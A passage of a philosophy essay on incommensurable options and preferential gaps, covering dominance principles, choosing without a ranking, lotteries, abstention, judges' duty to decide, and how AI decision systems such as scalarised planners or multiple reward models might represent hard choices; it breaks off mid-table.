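So if the principles are true, no two lives are incommensurable. The same proof works for groups of people. Perhaps we can't rank giving everyone in a group a modestly good life against giving half of them excellent lives and half mediocre ones. If we replace Ida and Tom with two such groups, and the careers with these two distributions, we get the same contradiction. We also get it if we replace one of the lives with never existing, which some philosophers think we can't rank against being alive.

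Tarsney and colleagues then extend completeness from outcomes to lotteries. They start with a lottery that has finitely many equally likely outcomes, and replace each outcome with an equally good one containing different people, so that nobody could exist in more than one of them. They then move all these people into a single state and leave the other states empty. Nobody's chances have changed, so by Personal Good the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. Once they do the same with a second lottery, we can compare the two lotteries by comparing two very large outcomes, so if we can always rank outcomes, we can rank the lotteries too. This step also requires transitivity, Stochastic Dominance and the assumption that any large enough group of people could realise a given amount of value.

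### Which principle to give up

A defender of gaps could keep Negative Dominance and reject Independence. Lederman proves that this is consistent, even if she also keeps Stochastic Dominance. On his theory, Mira treats a gamble as equivalent to its average whenever she can rank all of its prizes. She would therefore value an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) as much as a certain gain of one marble and one matchstick, but she needn't prefer the Hard Game to what she has. However, she can no longer evaluate every gamble by taking its average on each weighting. Rejecting Independence also doesn't help with Ida and Tom, because that argument doesn't use it.

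To answer it while keeping Negative Dominance, she would have to reject Personal Good. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject it. Suppose one lottery gives two people equally good lives however the coin lands, while another gives each of them slightly better prospects but guarantees that one ends up much worse off than the other. Personal Good favours the unequal lottery, but an egalitarian may prefer the equal one. One might also doubt that anyone benefits from a chance of something good that doesn't happen. But as Tarsney and colleagues say, neither reason has much to do with incommensurability. It would be strange if we had to become egalitarians to say that we can't rank an artist's life against a banker's.

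Rejecting Negative Dominance answers both arguments, and Francis and Gustafsson give an independent reason to reject it. Suppose an employer offers you either $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if you value both money and holidays linearly, the sure offer is better on average in both. It seems reasonable to prefer it to the toss even if you have a gap between it and each package you might win, but Negative Dominance then forbids that preference.

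They think the principle is mistaken because it counts only overall rankings of outcomes. When you can't rank two packages, you still have reasons on both sides, and those reasons still apply when you compare gambles. The reasons of money and the reasons of leisure each favour the plain offer overall.

Lederman isn't satisfied with this sort of answer. Suppose Mira may keep what she has or make one of the two trades, and she has no preference among the three. We then offer her only a choice between keeping what she has and playing the Hard Game. If Negative Dominance is false, she may now have to play, even though each of the game's prizes was available before and she preferred neither to what she had. Levi's E-admissibility makes this less puzzling, because it already rules out keeping what she has when both trades are available. At least one trade is worth 1 or more on every weighting,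 so keeping what she has is never best. But Lederman shares the objection that this rule makes what she may choose depend on what else is on offer.

The best reply to his worry is that a weaker principle explains why Negative Dominance seemed right. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. We can check this for Ida and Tom by adding the values of their lives on the musician's two weightings, with 10 and 4 for the careers and 0.5 for Ida's raise. The mixed lottery always totals 14. The matched lottery totals 20.5 on heads when art gets the higher value, and 20 on tails when banking does. So on either weighting the matched lottery has an outcome better than the mixed lottery's, though which outcome that is depends on the weighting. Tarsney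 and colleagues conjecture that this principle is compatible with their other assumptions when lotteries have finitely many outcomes.

Those who think incommensurability is vagueness can easily accept this, because they hold that one of Mira's trades is better than what she has, though it is indeterminate which. Someone who thinks value itself has gaps can't say that, and has to rely on the reasons behind each weighting, as Francis and Gustafsson do.

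We may also have to reject Negative Dominance for reasons unrelated to gaps. Tarsney and colleagues describe a process that creates one person in the first round and twice as many new people in each round after that. Each round has a one-in-three chance of being the last. People created in the last round have bad lives, worth −1 each, and everyone created earlier has a good life, worth +1. Anyone who comes to exist has a two-in-three chance of a good life. Yet the total is always −1, because each round adds one more person than all the earlier rounds together. If we reverse the good and bad lives, everyone's chances get worse, but the total is always +1. Personal Good implies that the original process is better. If outcomes with higher totals are better, Negative Dominance implies that it isn't, even though totals rank every outcome. So one of the two principles fails in infinite cases whether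 or not there are gaps, although the example doesn't show which.

A defender of gaps should therefore drop Negative Dominance. She must then sometimes prefer a gamble without preferring any of its possible outcomes to what she already has. If Mira plays the Hard Game and the coin lands heads, she will have four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles, and she won't prefer this to what she had before.

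## Is a choice without a ranking arbitrary?

Sooner or later, an agent with preferential gaps has to take one of two options that she doesn't rank. Critics call such a choice arbitrary, and they may be making any of four complaints:

- The choice is *groundless* because no reason supports the option she takes.
- It is *undetermined* because her reasons, taken together, don't support that option over its rival.
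- It is *inconsistent* because she treats like cases differently.
- It is *high-handed* because she subjects someone else to her whim.

Raz's musician can give good reasons for joining the orchestra, and she is choosing once, for herself. But she can't say that her reasons favour music over law overall, so they don't determine her choice.

Sartre's student has reasons too, such as his mother's dependence on him. If those reasons don't settle what he should do, his choice is undetermined. It may also seem high-handed, because his mother has to live with it.

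A hospital with one donated kidney is open to more of these complaints. Suppose Amina would live longer with the kidney than Carl would, but Carl suffers more on dialysis. The doctors think neither has the stronger claim, but they don't think the claims are equal either, because a further month of life for Amina wouldn't settle the matter. If they choose Amina, they can cite her extra years, so their choice isn't groundless. But Carl can object that those years didn't outweigh his suffering, that the doctors might have favoured a patient like him last month, and that his life depended on their mood.

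### Which choices are justified?

Whether an undetermined choice is unjustified depends on what justifies a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four theories of justification, which have different implications for the musician's choice between two careers.

| Theory | What justifies taking an option | Is either career justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | It is at least as good as every alternative | No |
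| Maximisation | No alternative is better | Yes, both |
| Comparativism | It is better than, as good as or on a par with every alternative | Both if they are on a par, neither if they are incomparable |
| Satisficing | It is good enough | Yes, both |

Optimisation leaves her with no justified choice even if the careers are on a par. This result is hardest to accept when there is also a third option that is clearly worse. Sen retells the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, so optimisation doesn't justify eating from either, although both are better than starving. But both are maximal, so on Sen's theory the donkey may eat from either.

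Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond*, replies that the threat of starvation is a reason to rank the haystacks as equals. But the threat of starvation gives the donkey the same reason to eat from each haystack, which doesn't show how the two compare. If adding a handful of hay to one wouldn't settle the choice, they aren't equally good.

Sen has also suggested treating all maximal options *as if* they were equally good. This can only be a rule for choosing, not a ranking. If it were a ranking, the musician would have to count law as equal both to music and to music with ten dollars more, even though the extra money makes music better.

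Jitendranath objects that if Sophie can't rank saving her son against saving her daughter, both options are maximal, so maximisation justifies her in choosing either. He thinks this is plainly the wrong result. But if the two options were exactly equal in value, optimisation would also justify either choice, and her position would be no less terrible. So the missing ranking can't be what makes her position terrible.

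He also argues from a principle about adding options. Suppose a doctor has good grounds for diagnosing tuberculosis, and a nurse asks whether the patient might have COVID-19 instead. If the doctor can decide between those two diagnoses, considering the new one can't leave her without a justified choice. More generally, suppose an agent has a justified choice from a set of options. If she also has a justified choice between a new option and any option she could justifiably take from that set, then she still has a justified choice when the new option is added.

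Combined with maximisation, this principle implies that every finite set of options contains a justified choice:

1. If there is only one option, no alternative is better, so it is maximal.
2. If there are two, at least one is maximal, because they can't each be better than the other.
3. By the principle, we can then add options one at a time without ever leaving the agent without a justified choice.

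Jitendranath calls a choice hard when the agent has no justified option. He thinks such choices clearly exist, so he rejects maximisation. A defender of maximisation can accept the proof and deny that hard choices in this sense exist, while agreeing that many choices are agonising. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, similarly argues that rational choice theory, which economists use, makes no choice difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be difficult.

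Chang, who defends comparativism, grants that an option seems justified as long as no stronger reasons defeat it. But she thinks that incomparable options never compete in the first place. In her view, maximisation seems plausible because narrower systems of rules do justify actions by default. No law regulates how often you brush your teeth, so brushing twice a day is legally justified, and any hairstyle is acceptable under the rules of chess. But practical reason covers every intentional action, so it leaves no room for justification by default.

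However, the rules of chess give nobody a reason to choose one hairstyle over another, whereas the musician has strong reasons to join the orchestra, but she can't compare them with her reasons to practise law. Chang would answer that without a comparison, these reasons can't justify the choice. Chang can still say that reason rules out a third job worse than both, and that the musician may plump for either of the other two. In practice, Chang and Sen may permit the same careers and disagree only about whether the choice between the remaining two is justified.

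Satisficing also permits both careers. Michael Slote argues that choosing what is good enough can be rational in itself, as well as a way to save effort. Chang objects that "good enough" still requires a comparison, though a satisficer could compare each career with a standard instead of with the other. Jitendranath doubts that anyone can set that standard without being arbitrary.

The hospital case raises a more serious problem for satisficing. Suppose a third patient would gain fewer years than Amina or Carl and is suffering less than either. Giving him the kidney might still do enough good to meet a reasonable standard, but Amina and Carl could both rightly complain. In Sophie's case, by contrast, neither outcome is good enough, so satisficing leaves her with no justified choice. Jitendranath wanted that verdict, but here it follows from how bad her options are, not from their being unranked.

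### Picking a tin and choosing a life

In their 1977 article *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of taking an option. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when we take an option because we prefer it, and pick when we take one despite being indifferent. He thinks people pick constantly, in shops and even in voting booths, and that government officials can sometimes sensibly do the same, since picking is easier than choosing.

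A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take that one rather than the other. She might say that it was nearer her hand, which explains her action but doesn't justify it. But she only needs to justify taking a tin. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing require different kinds of justification, and that in the right circumstances each is as desirable as the other. He also distinguishes picking from acting on a brute desire, following a hunch and tossing a coin.

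The musician isn't picking in the original sense, because she isn't indifferent. If her options are incomparable, Chang would say that she plumps. Chang considers comparing plumping to grabbing the nearest food after a long fast, but she thinks Sartre's idea of a free choice made without reasons is a better model. Neither comparison fits someone who has spent months weighing the merits of two careers.

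In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit holds that standard decision theory mainly suits medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. She uses "opting" for making a big decision that will transform the person who makes it, and contrasts it with conversion and drifting. Someone choosing between careers in music and law may develop different tastes and friendships depending on which she takes, so her choice may affect how she later judges both careers.

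How much depends on a decision is a separate matter from whether the options are ranked. If Chang is right that lemon sorbet and apple pie can be on a par, a diner can have no ranking between them, yet nobody minds if he takes whichever is closer. Choosing a career that way bothers people because so much depends on it.

### Reasons and the will

Raz offers the musician a different defence. He thinks that reasons more often make several options eligible than single one out, and that they can do so without being exactly balanced. On his view, the will selects among the eligible options. The musician's reasons make both careers eligible. If she joins the orchestra, she acts for the reasons that favour music, and she doesn't need a further reason for preferring it to law.

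Raz's simpler example is a choice between a pear and a banana, which he supposes are incomparable. He denies that wanting the pear is a reason to have it, but he thinks it can make taking the pear rational. Chang charges Raz with double counting. She also argues in *Hard Choices* that if the want didn't matter at the start, using it to decide replaces the original choice with a new one about which fruit you want, and in that choice the pear is better.

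Raz can avoid this objection if he doesn't use the want to justify taking the pear *over the banana*. The pear's merits justify eating it, and the want explains why you ate it rather than the banana. Raz would then be conceding that the choice is undetermined but denying that this is a fault. But this reply doesn't explain how someone facing a hard choice could rightly conclude that she has most reason to take one option, which Chang thinks sometimes happens. Raz would have to say that such a person is mistaken, or that she has already decided and is describing her decision as a discovery.

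When someone chooses among eligible options by an act of will, the choice can look like whim to others. The musician is entitled to choose this way because the life is her own. The doctors can't defend their decision on that ground, since Carl has no reason to accept a decision that depended on what they happened to want.

### When to toss a coin

If two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, a lottery is fair because it gives them the same chance and stops the doctors from favouring the patient they like more. The loser has much to regret but can't say that anyone treated her as less important.

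The doctors can justify giving Amina and Carl equal chances by saying that they have found no good reason to give either patient a larger one. They can't say that the two claims are equal, because they aren't. A lottery is in one way easier to defend here than in an exact tie. In a tie, one extra day of life for Amina would entitle her to the kidney outright, and Carl would lose his whole chance because of that day. One extra day doesn't have that effect when the claims can't be ranked.

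The doctors might prefer to set each patient's chance in the lottery by the proportion of acceptable weightings that favour that patient, using the idea that commensurability comes in degrees. If 60 per cent of the weightings favoured Amina, she would get a 60 per cent chance. This would be sensible only if each weighting deserved to count equally, which is hard to establish. No lottery is fair if one patient's claim is stronger, or if the doctors use it to avoid reading the files.

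A coin toss seems much less suitable for the musician. Elson attributes discomfort with the coin partly to the stakes, but the stakes are higher for Amina and Carl, and a lottery seems *more* suitable for them. A better explanation is that a coin takes the decision away from whoever would otherwise make it. In the hospital, that protects the patients from favouritism. The musician has nobody to protect from favouritism, and a coin would replace the judgement of the one person entitled to decide.

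Sartre's student does have his mother to consider, but a lottery wouldn't be a good way to respect her. She might be hurt to learn that he stayed because a coin landed heads, since she would value his staying partly because he did it for her sake.

An agent who always randomises between options she can't compare may also lose money over a series of choices. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows this, and shows that she can prevent the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. Suppose the musician tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the orchestra for the law firm and, if she leaves, tosses another to decide whether to pay $100 to come back. She has a one-in-four chance of ending up where she started, $100 poorer. She could avoid that by tossing only once, to choose between a plan to stay in the orchestra and a plan to move to the law firm and remain there.

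### Must she pick alike next time?

An agent who picks differently on different occasions may simply be free to pick either option each time. For example, a diner who had sorbet yesterday can have pie today. But when the effects of separate choices add up, picking differently can do harm.

Suppose the planner from the earlier example has to vote on two more projects. Enlarging the nature reserve would add 6 points for wildlife and subtract 5 for housing. Building on a meadow would subtract 7 points for wildlife and add 4 for housing. She still accepts any weight on wildlife from 0.3 to 0.7. Enlarging the reserve is an improvement only if the weight is above about 0.45, and building on the meadow only if it is below about 0.36. Her weights therefore don't rank either project against doing nothing, and she may approve either. But if she approves both, the town loses a point for wildlife and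 a point for housing, which is worse than doing nothing on every weighting.

She can avoid this by using the same weighting for both votes, since no single weighting favours both projects. That gives her a reason to keep the first weighting even if it was no better than the others. She could also consider the projects together and reject the combination, which would leave her free to use a different weighting on decisions that don't interact with these.

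Suppose the hospital held a lottery and Amina won. A month later, another kidney becomes available, and two more patients have the same needs as Amina and Carl. The hospital can treat like cases alike by holding the same lottery again, so it doesn't have to favour the patient who resembles Amina. If it copied the first result every time, every later patient like Carl would have no chance because of a lottery held before he needed a kidney.

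Sometimes a precedent supplies the missing reason. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but once everyone in a country drives on the left, each driver has a decisive reason to do the same, because other people rely on the convention.

A weaker precedent, like a small sweetening, may break a tie between equally good options without settling a choice between unranked ones. To settle that choice, a precedent has to be weighty, as it is on the road, or the agent has to consult it only after the merits fail to decide, as she does with Levi's second-order values. A lottery is also used after the merits fail to decide. Winning doesn't strengthen Amina's medical claim, but it entitles her to the kidney under a procedure that the hospital adopted before anyone knew the result.

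If Carl complains, the hospital can therefore reply that it had good reasons to treat Amina, that every similar pair of patients gets the same lottery, and that no doctor's preference decided the result. It can't tell him that her extra years outweighed his suffering, because its doctors don't believe they did.

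## Is not choosing an option at all?

The doctors with one kidney and two patients might refuse to decide because they think neither claim is stronger. The kidney would then go to waste, and Amina and Carl would both stay on dialysis. People say that refusing to choose is itself a choice. This is true if they mean that the doctors would be answerable for the result, but it doesn't follow that refusing amounts to taking one of the options or reveals a ranking.

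For Sophie, refusing is a third option, and the worst of the three. Sartre's student has no third option, because he stays at home for as long as he puts off his decision. But he may stay without ever thinking that staying is better, just as Sophie may refuse because she can't bring herself to speak.

### When it makes sense to hold back

Abstaining is sometimes better than every other option. Suppose the planner who can't rank a nature reserve against a block of flats learns that a free survey will show whether rare newts breed on the site. The reserve will score 25 for wildlife if they do and 1 if they don't, and she thinks the two results equally likely. The flats still score 10 for housing, and she still accepts any weight on wildlife from 0.3 to 0.7.

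| Weight on wildlife | Reserve now | Flats now | Wait, then take the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 7 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 0.7 | 9.1 | 3 | 10.25 |

She can't rank the two plans today, but she prefers waiting to both of them because it has the highest average score on every weighting. The survey will also let her rank the plans, since the reserve wins on every weighting if there are newts and the flats do if there are none. If the delay took a whole point off the score for waiting, however, that score would be only 6.25 at a weight of 0.3, and she couldn't rank waiting against building the flats at once. And if no survey result could change the scores much, she would face the same choice six months later.

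An agent may also hold back because the decision belongs to someone else. A doctor who can't rank two treatments should normally let the patient choose, even if the patient can't rank them either, because the patient has to live with the result. But an agent who hands over a decision may still be responsible for it. If the doctor passes the case to a colleague she knows always operates, she has come close to choosing surgery.

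Some refusals to choose do no harm. A donor who can't rank two charities can leave her money in the bank for a week, and neither charity will be much worse off. If she leaves it there for ten years, she has in effect decided to give to neither.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think harming someone is harder to justify than allowing a similar harm. If they are right, an agent who can't rank her options might seem safer doing nothing.

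A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs, even if two other people will die without them. In that case, the distinction between doing and allowing harm determines which option she should take, but it doesn't excuse her from having to take one. Nor does the distinction help when every option allows harm. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, treating either patient lets the other go without, and treating neither lets both go without.

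Sophie's case is harder, because naming a child makes her a participant in a murder. But both children will die if she refuses, and naming one would save the other, even if refusing would leave the whole crime to the guard. Perhaps she wrongs the child she gives up, and that is a reason against naming that child, but it is hard to believe that it outweighs the other's life. Sophie is also the children's mother, and a parent who lets her child die when she could prevent it isn't a bystander. In 1918, English judges upheld a father's murder conviction for letting his daughter starve.

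### Keeping to the status quo

An agent could make a policy of abstaining. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, the economist Bewley (2002) describes people who can't put exact probabilities on events and so can't rank many of the gambles they meet. He assumes they stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative, and calls this inertia. He thinks inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, so someone who moves to an option she can't rank against the status quo is just as rational.

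Suppose the musician would keep whichever contract she started with, even if the other career paid ten dollars more. No complete and transitive ranking fits both refusals to switch, just as none fits her willingness to take either career over a better-paid version of the other. So her habit doesn't hide a single ranking that puts the status quo higher.

Someone who refuses to trade either of two options for the other might have two sets of preferences, one for each starting point. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that economists who explain the refusals this way treat one person as several agents, and then can't tell whether a trade has made her better or worse off. One unchanging but incomplete set of preferences explains the same refusals. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, adds that refusing such trades protects her from harm, since she gives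 up what she has only for something clearly better. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, gives a similar account of the sunk cost effect.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found that people stick disproportionately to what they have, both in experiments and in university staff's choices of health and retirement plans. But this is weak evidence of a gap in their preferences. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, found the bias only when exactly one of the two options was ambiguous, even if that option was the status quo, a pattern Bewley's model doesn't predict. Some people may also simply prefer to keep things. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, discusses the view that a bias towards valuable things that already exist is rational. If someone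 who holds that view refuses to trade, they are acting on a preference, so the refusal doesn't show a gap.

Bewley gives an example in which inertia also leaves an agent worse off. A man's future income will be either 3 or 5, and he puts the chance of the lower figure somewhere between one in six and one in three. He borrows against this income without considering that someone might offer him insurance. When an offer comes, he refuses it because buying would make him better off at some probabilities in his range and worse off at others. But if he had planned for the offer by borrowing slightly more and buying a little insurance, he could have expected to do better at every probability in the range.

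The habit of not choosing also isn't neutral between people. If the planner leaves a meadow alone whenever no project is better on every weighting of the values involved, people who walk there will keep benefiting and people who need housing will keep losing out. She hasn't ranked wildlife above housing, but she has favored keeping things as they are over changing them, and she owes the people who lose out a reason for that.

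### Judges who must decide

Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, in the 1804 text reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), judges can be prosecuted for denial of justice if they won't give a ruling and offer the excuse that the law says nothing, is unclear or doesn't go far enough. Today a magistrate who still refuses after a warning or order from a superior risks a fine of €7,500 and a ban from public office of five to twenty years, according to the textbook *Les institutions judiciaires*.

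The duty to decide doesn't assume that the law always has an answer. Ricou (2015), in *Le silence au service de la production juridictionnelle du droit*, holds that every legal system has gaps, and that French judges have to fill them to avoid denying justice. Article 5 of the same code forbids judges to lay down general rules, so a judge must settle the dispute before her without making a rule for later ones. Default rules make the duty easier to meet when the facts are unclear. If a plaintiff can't prove his claim, the judge rejects it, and the defendant can rely on that decision.

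International judges have come closer to abstaining. The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the court replied in its *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). In the crucial paragraph, set out in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the judges held that such acts would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that they could not "conclude definitively" whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried the paragraph. Lawyers call a finding that the law gives no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", and *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (2010) criticises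 the opinion on that ground.

The even split is misleading because, as the Arms Control Association explains, the paragraph combined two questions, so judges could vote against it for opposite reasons. Three of the six who wrote dissenting opinions, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, thought the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Vice-President Schwebel thought the Court would have done better to give no opinion if it had no answer to the central question. Judge Higgins objected that a *non liquet* had no place in the Court's case law, and Judge Oda thought the Court should have declined the request. The seventh vote against came from Judge Guillaume, who wrote a separate opinion instead of a dissent. He held that where the law has no rule, states remain free to act.

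Judge Vereshchetin, who voted for the paragraph, defended it by arguing that a court settling a dispute may need to fill a gap in the law, but a court giving advice can just report the gap. That seems right as far as it goes, since no litigant was left without a judgment. Weiss (1997), who had been counsel for Malaysia, even called the opinion "near perfect" in *Notes on a Misunderstood Decision* and stressed that the judges had unanimously affirmed a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. But governments that wanted to keep their nuclear weapons as a last resort lost little from the Court's silence, so here too abstaining helped those whom the status quo already suited.

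The Court of Appeal judges who heard *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) in September 2000 were not free to decline to decide. Jodie's heart was keeping her conjoined twin, Mary, alive. If surgeons separated the girls, Mary would die within minutes, and if they didn't, both would probably die within three to six months. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, would not agree to kill one daughter to save the other. English law made each child's welfare the court's paramount consideration, but the twins' interests conflicted, so the court could not put both first. Lord Justice Ward said that "simply declining to decide" would be a "total abdication" of the court's duty.

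The judges could have left the matter to the parents. In an earlier case, the court had let parents refuse a liver transplant for a baby who was expected to die without one. One judge there said that the more room there is for genuine disagreement, the more a court should be influenced by the view that such decisions belong to parents. Ward greatly respected the wishes of the twins' parents but held that, once someone had brought the case to court, he had to reach his own judgment.

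He and his colleagues also refused to rely on the difference between doing and allowing. The trial judge had approved the operation by classing it as the withdrawal of Mary's blood supply. The appeal judges approved it even though they considered it a positive act. Lord Justice Robert Walker thought the operation was in Mary's interests as well as Jodie's, but the other two disagreed. Surgeons separated the twins in November, and Mary died while Jodie survived.

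Ward found the decision exceptionally difficult, but he still ranked the options, saying that the balance was "heavily in Jodie's favour". The case therefore shows that a court may have to decide when duties conflict, but not that it may have to decide when neither option is better.

### Right answers and gaps in the law

Ward remarked that judges usually decide medical cases of life and death convinced that there is only one right answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar view of hard cases in general. He argued that a judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole, and that under those principles one side nearly always has a right to win, even if lawyers will never agree which. He allowed that the two sides might tie, but thought this very rare in a developed legal system, because it has so many statutes and precedents that could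 favour one side over the other. He also insisted that "there is no right answer" is a positive claim that needs its own defence, so being unsure of the answer is not enough to justify it.

Dworkin is right about the burden of argument, and the small improvement argument is one attempt to meet it. His point about ties is less convincing. Having so much legal material makes exact equality unlikely, but a minor precedent that would break a tie need not settle a case in which the two claims are incommensurable.

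Raz argued that legal gaps arise where the law is vague, or where its rules conflict and nothing in the law resolves the conflict. He saw no gap where the law is simply silent, because an act that no law forbids is permitted, which is close to what Guillaume said about states. The nuclear weapons opinion seems to involve a gap of the second kind, because the majority set the rules protecting civilians against a state's right to survive. A judge who meets such a gap in an ordinary lawsuit must still decide, but on Raz's view she then makes new law on moral grounds.

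Dworkin objected that this is unfair to the loser, who has to pay for breaching a duty he didn't have when he acted. The objection is serious, but refusing to judge wouldn't remove the unfairness. If a builder and his client both have a claim to the same deposit, and the judge sends them away, whoever is holding the money keeps it. The parties need the dispute to end, and that is enough to explain why the court owes them a decision, so Article 4 is no evidence that Dworkin is right. If the judge really has found a gap, she should not tell the losing party that she had no choice under the law.

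## Can a machine be built to leave options unranked?

A judge who must rule on every case can still recognise that the law does not settle a particular one. Most automated decision systems cannot record such a finding, because their designers give every option a score and have the system choose the one that scores best.

### One score for every option

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how a self-driving car picks its path. At every moment, planning software calculates a penalty for each candidate path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and distance from the centre of the lane. It then picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. They call this way of combining several objectives into one number scalarisation. The weights determine how the car shares risk among the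 people on the road, though nobody claims that they express a defensible view about how to share it.

Scalarisation gives every option a number, as a single utility function does, so it rules out preferential gaps. It can represent a tie between two options, but not a pair that stays unranked after a small improvement to one of them.

Some methods keep the objectives separate. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and a Pareto method lists all such options. Wang's example is a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers nationwide gives the sickest patients a chance wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organ at risk. The researchers used historical US records to simulate hundreds of allocation policies, including one that ranked patients by medical urgency minus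 a fixed penalty for distance. For each policy they recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They discarded the policies that were not Pareto-optimal and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

Some of the options left on the list are easy to choose between. Wang imagines a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are Pareto-optimal because only the second brings cake, though nobody would hesitate. Similarly, if one liver policy prevented 300 more deaths than another but added a mile to the average journey, both would stay on the list.

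The list also doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties. Suppose a shopper would be exactly as happy with three apples and four oranges as with one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle has more of both fruits, so both are Pareto-optimal, as they would be if she couldn't rank them. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how she reacts to a slightly better bundle, which the list doesn't include.

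Entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options, wouldn't help either. An even spread can come from missing information or a tie as easily as from a gap in the ranking.

### A limit on machines or on one design

The philosopher Bryce Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" some choices. He relies on Chang's account of parity. Machine learning requires an objective function, a formula that gives each result a single score, and no such scores can represent two options that are on a par. He adds that a system can't avoid the problem by inferring the function from people's choices, because if someone creates her reason by committing to an option, there was no complete function to infer before she chose.

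Goodman's main case is an algorithm that recommends job applicants. To make it fair, its designers have to define fairness, and the possible definitions conflict. Suppose 40 of every 100 women who apply would do the job well, but only 20 of every 100 men, and the algorithm has no other useful information about them. If it gives each woman a score of 40 per cent and each man 20 per cent, the scores are accurate for both groups, but a man who would do the job well gets a lower score than a woman who would. Giving everyone 30 per cent removes that difference, but the score is too low for the women and too high for the men. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that conditions like these are generally incompatible. He concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people, as moral agents, can commit to one.

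The proof shows that the definitions conflict, but not that they are on a par. One of them could still be the better definition for hiring. To rule that out, Goodman would need something like the small improvement argument. His limit also applies only to systems with a single objective function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that a set of functions can represent gaps, and a computer can store such a set.

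In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that engineers redesign machines to recognise hard choices and bring people in when one arises. She also criticises designers for replacing the value they care about with a measurable proxy, such as using years of experience to measure how good someone is at a job. No such proxy tracks a value in every setting. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she therefore argues that AI that works with values directly would have to be "small AI", with separate algorithms for separate kinds of choice.

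*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team of engineers and philosophers are developing simplified versions of such a system. In recruitment, the system would apply the employer's criteria and flag hard choices for the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values matter most in that appointment, and that decision would also change how the algorithm treats later applicants.

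Chang thinks machines can't exercise this power of commitment for us, according to *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell. The philosophers Arto Laitinen and Otto Sahlgren also doubt that robots have the normative powers needed to make such a commitment. If a commitment creates a reason, predicting the commitment can't replace making it. A machine might predict that the committee would back the more imaginative applicant, but the prediction wouldn't give the committee the reason that backing her would. Anyone who doubts that people can create reasons by willing them will see less difference between people and machines here.

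Chang also claims that it is never "intrinsically permissible" to settle a hard choice by tossing a coin, meaning that the way the options compare never makes it permissible. She would allow a coin toss in cases of vagueness. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies her theory to AI design but differs from her by treating the difficulty as vagueness. The lottery for Amina and Carl is no counterexample to her claim, because it is justified by fairness rather than by the way their claims compare. But Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and it is hard to find anything wrong with it.

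It isn't obvious that machines need to recognise hard choices. Wang points out that people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without requiring this. But AI systems are more general, and people supervise them less directly. Wang also imagines ethics experts who agree completely about which values matter and are certain that no exact exchange rate between those values is correct. A system that uses one exact rate would treat as settled a question that all the experts regard as open. This is the strongest reason to want machines that recognise hard choices, because it applies even when nobody is ignorant or disagrees.

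### Several reward models that must agree

Wang separates two problems that Goodman and Chang tend to treat as one. To identify a hard choice, a system must distinguish a gap from a tie and from a preference. To resolve it, the system must come to prefer one option through deliberation. Wang argues that current AI agents can do neither, but suggests a way to do the first.

Wang suggests giving the system several reward models, each combining the objectives with slightly different weights. The system ranks one option above another only if every model scores it higher. Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person in two minds to a jury in which each member holds one permissible ranking. Wang doesn't test the proposal.

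Suppose a travel agent's software scores destinations on value for money and architecture. Each of its three models gives value for money a weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and architecture the rest. Lisbon scores 70 for value and 50 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 50 and 68. A small discount raises Lisbon's value score to 71. A drab resort scores 72 for value and 20 for architecture.

| Weight on value for money | Lisbon | Lisbon with discount | Barcelona | Resort |
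|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 58 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60.5 | 59 | 46 |
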